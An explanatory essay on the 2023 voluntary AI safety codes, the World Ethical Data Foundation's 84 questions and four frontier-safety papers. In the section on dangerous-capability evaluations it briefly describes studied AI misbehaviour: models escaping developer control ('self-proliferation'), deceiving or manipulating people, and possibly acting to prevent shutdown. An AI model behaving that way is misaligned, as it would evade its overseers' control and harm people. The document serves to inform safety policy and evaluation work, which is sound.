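# The 2023 guidelines for safe AI systems, and what voluntary codes can and cannot guarantee

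## What is a voluntary AI code, and why did so many appear in 2023?

A voluntary AI code is a published set of practices for building or running artificial intelligence that developers are not legally required to follow. Governments and non-profit groups issued several such codes in 2023, most of them between July and October. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence*, a news report from July 2023, describes a checklist of 84 questions for developers from the World Ethical Data Foundation, a non-profit group of people from technology companies and universities. Other codes came from the White House, the Canadian and British governments, and the G7 group of large industrial democracies.

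### The basic terms

Codes of this kind are much older than AI. *Voluntary Codes* (1998), a leaflet from Canada's federal industry department, then called Industry Canada, defines them as "non-legislatively required commitments" by which companies and other organisations try to influence or control behaviour. They go by many names, such as codes of conduct, codes of practice or guidelines. The department's *Voluntary Codes and the Consumer Interest* (1996) gives the example of the care label in a shirt, which the garment industry adopted voluntarily.

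Unlike a voluntary code, a binding rule is a legal requirement that a public authority or a court can enforce with a penalty or an order. A health inspector who finds rats in a restaurant kitchen can close the restaurant even if the owner never promised to keep it clean. Voluntary codes can still have some legal consequences. Industry Canada warned that breaking a code can lead to regulatory or civil liability. For instance, a company that advertises that it follows a code and then ignores it might face a claim that it misled its customers.

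A signatory is a company that has publicly agreed to a code or a set of commitments. Anthropic and Meta became signatories in July 2023, when they and five other companies agreed to the White House commitments. The thousands of people who signed open letters about AI that year are not signatories in this sense, because they made a demand without committing to anything themselves.

Much of the 2023 material concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. The exact boundary varies between texts. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", which included GPT-4. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applies the pledges that mention particular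 models only to models more powerful overall than any then released, which excludes GPT-4.

Three more terms come up constantly:

- Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt by testers to make a system fail or behave harmfully, so that the developer can fix the faults. A biologist might spend a week trying to coax an unreleased chatbot into explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen.
- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run it, so a thief who copied the weights from a company's servers could use the model on other machines, beyond the company's control.
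- A system card, or model card, is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 was fresh enough in March 2023 for Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, to give it an item of its own.

### A mass product ahead of the law

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview to gather feedback, and admitted that it would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior" (OpenAI, 2022). The investment bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had 57 million users by the end of December and probably 100 million monthly users by the end of January, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), published by ITIF, a US technology-policy think tank. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million monthly users, and Instagram two and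 a half years. Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* that UBS based its estimates on data from a web-analytics firm.

Legislation moves more slowly than voluntary codes. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The Council, which represents the member states, settled its position in December 2022 (Radel-Cormann, 2024, *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*). The European Parliament voted on its position only on 14 June 2023, by 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Historic Timeline*), and negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023. The Act bound nobody in 2023, because both institutions still had to adopt the text formally, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* puts the start of application in 2026.

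The United States and the United Kingdom had no general AI statute, though their existing laws on matters such as privacy and consumer protection still applied. The law firm DWT advised in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding American requirements would take time to pass through the legislative process. The British government preferred to let each industry's regulator oversee AI under a set of principles, according to Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. Canada had a bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but a parliamentary committee was still studying it that autumn.

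Canada and the United States openly presented their codes as interim measures until binding rules arrived. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) calls the code a "critical bridge" to the planned law. The White House called its July commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again promised regulatory action alongside the pledges. The G7 leaders made no such promise when they welcomed their code in a G7 (2023) statement, and the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes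 it as voluntary guidance, which each jurisdiction may implement in its own way.

The 2023 codes fit an older pattern. Industry Canada considered the word "voluntary" something of a misnomer, because firms typically adopt codes in response to a threat, such as a new law, a competitor or a consumer boycott. Chemical companies started their Responsible Care programme after a series of disasters had damaged public confidence in them and raised the prospect of tighter regulation. The department also listed the conditions in which codes tend to work best, and AI in 2023 met only some of them. The industry had a small number of leading companies and faced a believable threat of government action, but it was not mature or stable. The department warned that a voluntary agreement can block or delay a law that the public needs.

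### Two open letters

Public pressure on governments grew through the spring, and two short texts did much to focus it. One was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, to make systems that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

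The signers also wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, a system of auditing and certification, and liability for harm. They quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point" and argued that the time had come. Dezeen's *Experts propose guidelines for ethical AI development in open letter* names Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signers. The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures, but no leading lab announced the pause.

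The second text, published on 30 May, was a single sentence. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It made no request, set no deadline and proposed no regulator. Its organisers aimed only to make severe risks easier to discuss, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement's brevity probably helped to widen the list of signers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did the prize-winning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but Meta's leaders did not.

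The second text was arguably more awkward for a government. Ministers could dismiss the pause letter as the view of outsiders and rivals, but here the heads of three leading developers were comparing the risks of their own field to nuclear war. A statute would take years, but the White House announced the first seven signatories to a set of pledges less than eight weeks later. The timing does not prove that the text prompted the pledges. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from an American privacy group, notes that the administration had already announced new efforts on responsible AI two months before the July commitments. Not every expert shared the alarm, either. Dezeen also reported a letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing, which called AI a "force for good", although it too supported regulation.

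### The texts of 2023 in order

Two items in the sequence below differ from the rest. In October, six companies published their own safety policies at the request of Britain's Technology Secretary (UK government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). A few days later, the countries at the AI Safety Summit adopted the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement between states that the UK government published.

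| Date (2023) | Text | Issuer | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | AI Risk Management Framework | National Institute of Standards and Technology (US) | Organisations that build or use AI |
| 22 March | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | All AI labs and, failing them, governments |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety | Nobody in particular |
| July | 84 questions | World Ethical Data Foundation | Developers, their teams and testers |
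| 21 July | Voluntary commitments | White House | Seven companies |
| 12 September | Voluntary commitments, second round | White House | Eight more companies |
| 27 September | Code of conduct for generative AI | Government of Canada | Organisations that develop or manage general-purpose generative AI |
| 27 October | *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* | UK government | A very small number of frontier developers |
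| 27 October | Company safety policies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | The public, at the UK government's request |
| 30 October | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 | Organisations that develop the most advanced AI |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley Declaration | Countries at the AI Safety Summit | The governments themselves |

Of the seven companies that made the July commitments, all but Inflection also published a policy in October (Google did so through DeepMind). In a little over three months, a company such as OpenAI came within the scope of four government texts, none of which it was legally required to follow.

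### Five questions to put to any code

With so many overlapping texts, a common set of questions helps. The idea has a precedent in the Office of Consumer Affairs' *An Evaluative Framework For Voluntary Codes* (2000), a Canadian government guide to judging how well a code works and how to improve it. For AI codes, five questions cover most of the ground:

1. Whom does the code address? Companies outside it can take what Industry Canada called a "free ride": consumers feel safer than they should, and the firms that do conform lose out.
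2. What exactly must they do? An outsider can tell whether a company tested a model's hacking skills before release. Nobody can tell whether it "took safety seriously". The UK government stated that it was not mandating any particular combination of policies, which left a company nothing to breach.
3. What evidence must they show? The answer may be a bare assurance, a system card, or full test results for an outside expert to examine.
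4. Who checks? Verification means a check by someone outside the company that it did what it claims. Industry Canada described an Australian code on the purity of fruit juice under which a manufacturer who suspects a competitor can have the rival's juice tested by an independent laboratory.
5. What follows a breach? It could be a fine, expulsion from a scheme, bad publicity or nothing.

The July commitments drew criticism on the last two points from the start. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted that some of the commitments call for third-party oversight without specifying who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. EPIC also found no method of accountability in the announcement.

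The pause letter is more specific than one might expect of a petition. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and called for a government moratorium if the labs did not. They wanted the pause to be verifiable but did not explain what a lab would have to show, or to whom, to prove that it had stopped.

### Compliance and adequacy

A code can pass all five questions and still fail to protect people. Suppose a restaurant follows every item on its hygiene checklist, and an inspector confirms it. The cooks wash their hands, keep the fridge cold and keep raw chicken off the salad board. But the checklist doesn't mention allergens, and a customer with a peanut allergy ends up in hospital after a waiter serves her satay sauce.

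The restaurant complied perfectly with its checklist, but the checklist was inadequate. A company complies with a code if it does what the code says, and the code is adequate if doing so would keep the risk acceptably low. A careful cook can also run a safe kitchen without ever having seen the checklist.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the cooks skip the hand-washing, inspections and fines may help. They would not have helped the customer with the allergy, even if the checklist had been law, because inspectors would have been enforcing a list that didn't mention peanuts. To fix the list, someone would have had to know that peanuts were missing. When Industry Canada cautioned that voluntary codes may be insufficient on their own where health or safety is at stake, it was concerned with the consequences of non-compliance, which legal enforcement can address.

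AI developers in 2023 had little experience of what makes AI systems harmful, and the officials who drafted the codes acknowledged this. The White House text describes safety evaluation, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry". The UK government expected that some measures in its own paper might prove infeasible or undesirable, and that there were valuable measures nobody had yet considered.

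## What did the World Ethical Data Foundation's 84 questions ask developers?

The World Ethical Data Foundation's *Me-We-It*, subtitled "The Open Standard for Responsible AI", is a list of questions for people who build AI systems. Many concern the origin of the data, the biases a system might pick up, and privacy and copyright law. The foundation set no pass mark. It asked developers to save their answers but did not ask them to publish any.

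### Authors, signers and purpose

According to the BBC, the foundation started in 2018 and had 25,000 members, including staff at Meta, Google and Samsung, when it released the list. The idea came from Vince Lynch, who advises the foundation's board and sells AI through his company, IV.AI. Advertising Week's *Vince Lynch* names Netflix, Uber and Walmart among the businesses he has worked with on AI products. The Law Society Gazette's *Experts set out plans for 'more ethical' AI* (2023) reported the launch on 20 July, a day before the White House announced its first commitments.

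Hundreds of people signed, and Dezeen named the author Cory Doctorow, the intellectual property lawyer Elizabeth Rothman, and current and former employees of Facebook, Google and Amazon among them. Some signers had ties to the project. Doctorow had joined the foundation's advisory board in September 2022, according to the World Ethical Data Forum's *Anne-Marie Eklund Löwinder*, and several others worked for the foundation or for IV.AI. Anyone could sign through a web form, and the signers include a concert pianist, a Brooklyn bookshop owner and many students in Uganda. A linguist at Google also signed, but her signature did not commit the company to anything.

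The foundation had three aims: to advise the industry on building more ethical AI, to help the public understand how developers build it, and to give people somewhere to ask questions. It called the text an "Open Suggestion" rather than an open letter, and described it as version 1 of many. It admitted it was "unlikely to get this completely right" and invited edits through GitHub, a website where programmers work on shared files. The tone seems deliberately different from that of the extinction statement seven weeks earlier, and the foundation complained on its project page of "doomerism narratives that play into hysteria".

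### Three stages and three viewpoints

The foundation sorted the questions by stage of work (training, building, testing) and by viewpoint. Each person on the project answers the "Me" questions alone, and the team answers the "We" questions together. The "It" questions are about the model and its effect on the world. Testing includes "tagging", in which people label data, for example by marking which photographs show a cat.

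The table gives one question from each of the nine groups, with the number of questions in the group.

| Stage | Me | We | It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | "Do I feel rushed or pressured to input data from questionable sources?" (17) | "Does the whole team understand where the training data came from?" (11) | "What are the likely biases inherent in the data?" (8) |
| Building | "What are my human biases that impacted my goals and reasoning?" (7) | "Are all the stakeholders engaging in this step of the process?" (8) | "What is the intended use of the model once it is trained?" (14) |
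| Testing | "Is the data I'm using for testing sufficient for analysing how the model performs?" (6) | "If the data is tagged by people, who are the people?" (14) | "Did the results … match our intent for the model outputs?" (8) |

These numbers add up to 93, although the launch reports give 84. Eight questions repeat earlier ones, with at most "I" changed to "we", and removing them leaves 85. The question about privacy legislation appears in four of the nine groups. The journalists may also have seen a different version, since the BBC mentioned a question about whether users can tell that they are dealing with an AI, which is not in the letter on the foundation's website.

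### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a small company is building a model that ranks job applicants for large employers. The team works through four of the questions.

1. "What are the likely biases inherent in the data?" The team is training the model on ten years of one employer's hiring decisions, and managers there mostly hired men. The model may therefore learn to favour men. Deleting the applicants' sex from the data may not prevent this, because a CV that mentions a women's football team gives it away.
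2. "What is the intended use of the model once it is trained?" Recruiters will read the 50 highest-ranked applications out of 2,000. The company's brochure promises that a human makes every decision, but in practice the model will reject 1,950 people whose applications no human has read.
3. "How can the model be shut down? Under what circumstances must that happen?" An engineer can switch it off in minutes. However, nobody has decided what would justify doing so, or who could give the order.
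4. Could "self-interested stakeholders or realities of funding" prevent a shutdown? Yes. The main investor will pay the next instalment only if three employers are using the model by December, so the managers who would have to order a shutdown would lose money by it.

The questions raise issues that a team in a hurry could easily miss, but no answer counts as a fail. A team can write down that its investor would resist a shutdown, start selling the model the next morning, and still have done everything the foundation asked. Dezeen noted that the questions about data also don't prohibit the use of anything outright.

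The questions about haste and funding address real pressures. In a survey of software developers, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 respondents who put deadlines first said that this priority interfered with ethical considerations. So did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first, though both groups are small. Spotting a problem may not be enough to fix it. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) cites research by Widder and colleagues in which engineers who identified an ethical concern often lacked the power to address it.

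Customers may have more power. Willo, a recruitment platform in Glasgow, told the BBC it had at one point paused development of its own AI tool because customers raised ethical concerns. Willo also said it left hiring decisions entirely to employers, the kind of claim the second question above can test.

### The five questions applied to the list

The foundation addressed its questions to "every AI team and individual builder", but no company has accepted any duty under them. It asks developers to put the questions to themselves, ideally every day. An outsider could check at most that a file of answers exists.

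The foundation comes closest to asking for disclosure when it asks whether the developer has used a model card to communicate risks. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, another set of documentation questions for machine learning, has a more demanding aim, because its steering committee wanted the answers to support internal and external audits. The foundation named no auditor. It hoped that developers would "hold each other accountable", but it provided no means of doing so and no consequence for ignoring the list.

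Customers could supply some of what is missing. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Responsible AI* that some customers had already asked for contractual assurances that an AI system complied with a published code of ethics. An employer could likewise refuse to buy the hiring model until the company handed over its answers. If the contract guaranteed that those answers were true, the employer could sue over a false one.

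### Subjects covered and left out

Bias gets the most attention. Seventeen of the 93 questions mention it by name, and others cover the diversity of the team, the taggers and the test users. One is about neighbourhood data, which can act as a proxy for membership of a disadvantaged group even after the developer removes the obvious labels. This question would be useful to the hiring team if its data included postcodes.

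Five questions are about copyrighted material, though the examples in four of them are all kinds of personal data, such as health and payment records. Three more ask whether the team has considered the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft. The foundation also asked about the people who tag the data, whom many codes overlook. It asked who they are, what instructions they receive and whether they are "humanely treated".

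The foundation barely addressed the dangers that worried the signers of the extinction statement. It asked about the model's "possible dangers" and whether the team has a plan for the worst case, but it did not suggest a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Its closest question to the theft of model weights was "Who controls the model?" It asked about tests on users "in the live environment" but never mentioned independent testers. A live trial may reveal that a hiring model ranks women too low, and the company can then correct it, but a live trial would reveal too late that a model can help someone make a weapon.

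So whether the list is adequate depends heavily on what the team is building. For the hiring model, the main risks are probably bias, privacy and unclear responsibility, which the questions cover well. But a frontier developer could answer every question honestly without ever testing for the most serious harms.

### Do such texts change developers' decisions?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested a better-known text, the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked each to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the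 ACM code was the backbone, and showed them a short version of it.

Every participant then read 11 scenarios and chose between two actions, or answered "unsure". In one scenario, a developer could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would take the data home, as did six of the 56 who had not. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for either students or professionals.

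This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. A larger sample might have revealed a small effect. Participants also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. McNamara and colleagues noted that several studies in other fields had found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, though others had found no effect. Reading a general code also differs from writing answers about one's own project.

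News stories may have more influence than principles. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal, and none of them would have written such software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. The researchers could not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, so students who follow the news may simply be more cautious. Still, the result supports the foundation's question about whether the team knows of similar models and how they turned out.

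A later experiment comes closer to the hiring example. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine learning engineers each build a model to predict people's maths skills from details on a job application. Most of the engineers were on a university training course. The researchers divided them at random into four groups:

- One group received training data from an unrepresentative sample of people.
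- A second received data without that flaw.
- A third received the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct the flaw.

The reminder is the closest of these to a question on a checklist. It made the predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most of those given the paper did not follow its advice and ended up with worse models than engineers who received only the reminder. The main cause of biased predictions was the flawed data. A team is therefore right to ask about bias in its data, but asking will probably do little good unless the team then finds better data.

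Cowgill and colleagues also tested an assumption behind the foundation's many questions about diversity, and found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased code. But men were more likely to make the same errors as other men, so averaging men's and women's predictions gave better results. A mixed team may therefore help if it combines its members' work.

Research on written questions is also mixed. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) cites a study in which practitioners struggled to see what questions about their datasets had to do with responsible AI. But a 2021 paper by Karen Boyd, listed in the bibliography of *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), found that such questions help engineers notice ethical issues in training data, according to its title. Engineers must also act on the issues they notice. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in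 Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), based on seven interviews and a survey of 51 practitioners, concluded that organisations do too little to apply ethical guidelines in their daily work.

### The case for a checklist

A checklist can be useful even if it rarely changes a decision on its own. It gives engineers, lawyers and customers common terms for discussing questions such as who controls the model. Pinsent Masons found the foundation's questions "still very general" but praised their accessible language and recommended them as a starting point for companies that had not yet written their own code. Earlier research that McNamara and colleagues cite suggests that a code can also give employees a reason to refuse unethical work.

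Saved answers also form a written record. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed a similar record for training data, partly to increase transparency and accountability. The creator of a dataset answers set questions about how and why they made it. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) also recommends recording the options a team rejected. If rejected applicants later sued over the hiring model, the record could show that the team had known about the male-dominated data before the first sale. This risk might tempt a cautious company to keep its answers vague.

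Asking about copyright before training costs almost nothing and could also save developers money. Lynch told the BBC that a developer who finds copyrighted material in a trained model may have to train the whole model again, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It is unclear how many developers adopted the list. In August 2023, the law firm Freeths wrote in *World ethical data foundation publishes "Me-We-It"* that engagement with the list "remains to be seen".

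The foundation also wanted to reach people who will never build a model. A job applicant who reads the list learns that someone chose the training data and that someone should be able to switch the model off, and can ask the employer about both. Some questions are harder to follow because they mention "transfer learning", "ensemble models" and "instrumental variables" without explaining them, although the foundation promised simple language without jargon.

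## What safety practices did AI researchers recommend in 2023?

In 2023, researchers recommended that developers of the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine them, protect their weights from theft, and hold a model back if the test results were bad. Most of this advice is in four papers published between May and October. It has little in common with the World Ethical Data Foundation's list.

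### A survey of 51 experts

The longest list of practices comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts whether "AGI labs" should follow each of 50 practices. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The labs were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which say they want to build AGI, and Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research.

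Fifty-one experts replied between 26 April and 8 May. They rated each practice from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For the average practice, 85% agreed somewhat or strongly and fewer than 5% disagreed. Seven practices won the agreement of 98%:

- assessing a powerful model's risks before deploying it
- testing it for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning an outside audit of the model
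- commissioning outside red teams
- restricting who can use the model, and how
- monitoring its use and its effects on society
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it

The five practices with the lowest average scores nearly all involve telling or showing somebody else what the company is about to release.

| Practice | All respondents | Staff of AGI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Notify other labs before deploying a powerful model | 0.4 | 0.7 |
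| Do not deploy models much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise a model before deployment | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Notify people whom the model will harm | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Notify a government body before deployment | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Of the 50 practices, only notifying other labs lacked majority support, with about 42% in favour. Overall, lab staff supported the practices more than academics or civil society did, but they were less supportive of notifying a government, which academics rated at 1.5. They also gave less support than other respondents to pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9). These differences could be due to chance, because the groups were small and no difference on any single practice was statistically significant.

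The high scores partly reflect vague wording, as Schuett and colleagues suspected. One statement was that "a significant fraction" of a lab's employees should work on safety, which respondents could agree with whether they had 5% or 50% in mind. The statements also included no dates, so one respondent may have meant "now" and another "when AGI is close".

The survey is good evidence that specialists in severe AI risks agreed with one another, but weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The researchers who ran it picked people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and admitted that they probably favoured people they knew. Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI labs, and 11 of the 33 who agreed to be named were at Google DeepMind. The researchers suggested that later surveys include safety engineers and experts from aviation or nuclear power. None of the survey's 50 statements mentions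 bias, privacy or copyright, the main subjects of the foundation's questions.

AI companies already followed some of these practices in 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all used red teams, but Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any lab had a chief risk officer, a risk committee on its board or an internal audit team. By 2026 the three companies routinely did red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations before major releases, and published system cards with some of the results.

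### How a dangerous-capability evaluation leads to a decision

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account from 2023 of how dangerous-capability evaluations work. The team included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They used "extreme risk" to mean, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

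Suppose a developer is training a new general-purpose model and worries that criminals might use it for hacking.

1. The developer chooses a capability. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine, among them hacking, deception, acquiring weapons, building other AI systems, and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its developer's control and pays for its own computing power. For hacking, the relevant skills include finding flaws in software, writing code to exploit them, and avoiding detection after a break-in.
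2. Testers measure it. They might start with a known flaw in a practice program and work up to a mock company network, so that they can see the model approaching a dangerous level before it gets there. They also try clever prompts and extra training, because a model may have abilities that a simple question does not bring out.
3. The developer compares the result with a threshold. Shevlane and colleagues offered a rule of thumb: treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims itself. They gave no score, so our developer has to draw the line. It might decide that a model crosses the line if it can take over the mock network without human help.
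4. The developer acts on the comparison. If the model is well below the line, training goes on. If it is close to the line or over it, the developer can pause to find out why, change the training data or methods, or train a smaller model instead. Before release, it faces a similar choice between releasing the model, adding safeguards and withholding it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) covered the release decision in more detail, proposing four levels of risk and using biology as the example.

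| Assessed risk | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Release without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new ideas | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch closely, perhaps for 12 months |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Check who the customers are, prohibit some uses and monitor the rest |
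| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Do not release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

Besides testing what a model can do, Shevlane and colleagues wanted to test whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. They called this second kind of test an alignment evaluation and expected it to be harder to build. A chatbot may say that it doesn't mind being shut down, for example, but that reveals little about what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it.

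Testing was at an early stage. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Google DeepMind was developing a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Shevlane and colleagues wanted the developer, outside researchers and independent auditors all to run tests, but noted there were not yet enough auditors.

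They also wanted testing to continue after release, because users discover new ways to get more out of a model. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. A good result before release can therefore go out of date, and testing misses some dangers altogether.

### The case for regulators

In the example above, the developer picks the threshold, marks its own test and decides what to do about the result. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in July that self-regulation was "unlikely to provide sufficient protection" against the risks of frontier models. The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although none of them spoke for an employer and not all of them endorsed every claim.

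"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, gives three reasons for regulating frontier models in particular. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and models spread quickly. For example, in February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. A fine would not have recovered the weights, which is an argument for checking a model before anyone outside the company can copy it.

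Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments build up three things:

- Safety standards. Developers, independent researchers and consumer representatives would write them, and they could later become law.
- Visibility. Regulators would learn what companies are building through compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- Enforcement. A supervisory authority could name companies that break the standards, fine them or bar them from the market.

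The most drastic option was to require a company to get a licence before releasing a frontier model by showing that it met the standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. Anderljung and colleagues also considered licences for training a model, since it can be stolen before release and the company's own staff may already be using it. They compared this to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs before it can fly in the United States. But they would have reserved licences for the riskiest work, and thought requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

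### A spending target and a list of demands

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), the last of the four papers, was aimed directly at politicians. It was published on 24 October, a week before the AI Safety Summit. The signatories of this "consensus paper" came from China, Europe, Israel and North America. They included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, according to Carrier Management (2023), an insurance news site.

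"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", a 2023 paper, recommends that big technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Compliance would be hard to check because the paper does not specify which work counts. For example, a company that trains a chatbot to refuse insulting requests could classify the cost as safety spending or as product improvement.

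Bengio and colleagues asked more of governments than of companies. They wanted regulators to require:

- registration of models
- reports of incidents
- protection for whistleblowers
- monitoring of how companies develop models and use supercomputers

Researchers also recommended that regulators get access to advanced systems before release, so that they could test for dangerous capabilities themselves. They said developers should be legally liable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable future models, they said governments should be ready to license development, halt it, and require security good enough to keep out hackers working for a hostile state. They said small and predictable models should be spared needless bureaucracy.

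Until regulation arrived, the plan called for companies to publish voluntary "if-then" commitments, which state in advance what they will do if a model has a particular dangerous ability. Our developer could promise, for instance, that if a model takes over the mock network, nobody outside the company will get access to it until independent testers have approved the safeguards. The company would then be setting the threshold before it knows the test result and has a launch date to protect. Companies later included such promises in their safety frameworks, which are their own policies on which dangers to test for and how to respond.

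### Agreement on practices, differences on compulsion

All four groups recommended dangerous-capability evaluations, scrutiny by outsiders, incident reports and strong protection against theft. They also agreed that a bad enough result should stop a model's development or release. Their agreement is less impressive than it would be if the groups were independent, because their members overlapped. Markus Anderljung helped write three of the papers and Yoshua Bengio two, and several people who answered the survey also helped write the other papers. Anderljung and colleagues cited the survey's percentages to support their own standards.

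The researchers differed more on how far to compel companies. Schuett and colleagues hoped that labs would adopt the practices voluntarily. They described a path in which companies experiment, the best practices spread, standards bodies write them down and legislators make them law. But the need for enforcement was a central theme of a workshop they held with 21 of the invited experts. Shevlane and colleagues wrote mainly for developers, but suggested that policymakers require outside audits of highly capable models. Anderljung and colleagues wanted an authority with real powers, but worried that rules written too early would become rigid and outdated. Bengio and colleagues worried more about delay, and urgently wanted registration, reporting and liability.

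Before the G7 issued its voluntary code on 30 October, prominent supporters of these practices, including some employees of the companies concerned, had said in print that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

### Did the focus on extreme risks neglect present harms?

Other researchers thought this attention to catastrophe was a mistake. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, argued in a comment for the Oxford Internet Institute that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to the people whom AI is harming today. They also pointed to environmental damage, such as the water that data centres use for cooling.

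Editors at the journal Nature added a political objection, arguing in an editorial that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology firms because it attracts investment, spurs countries to compete and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also complained that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

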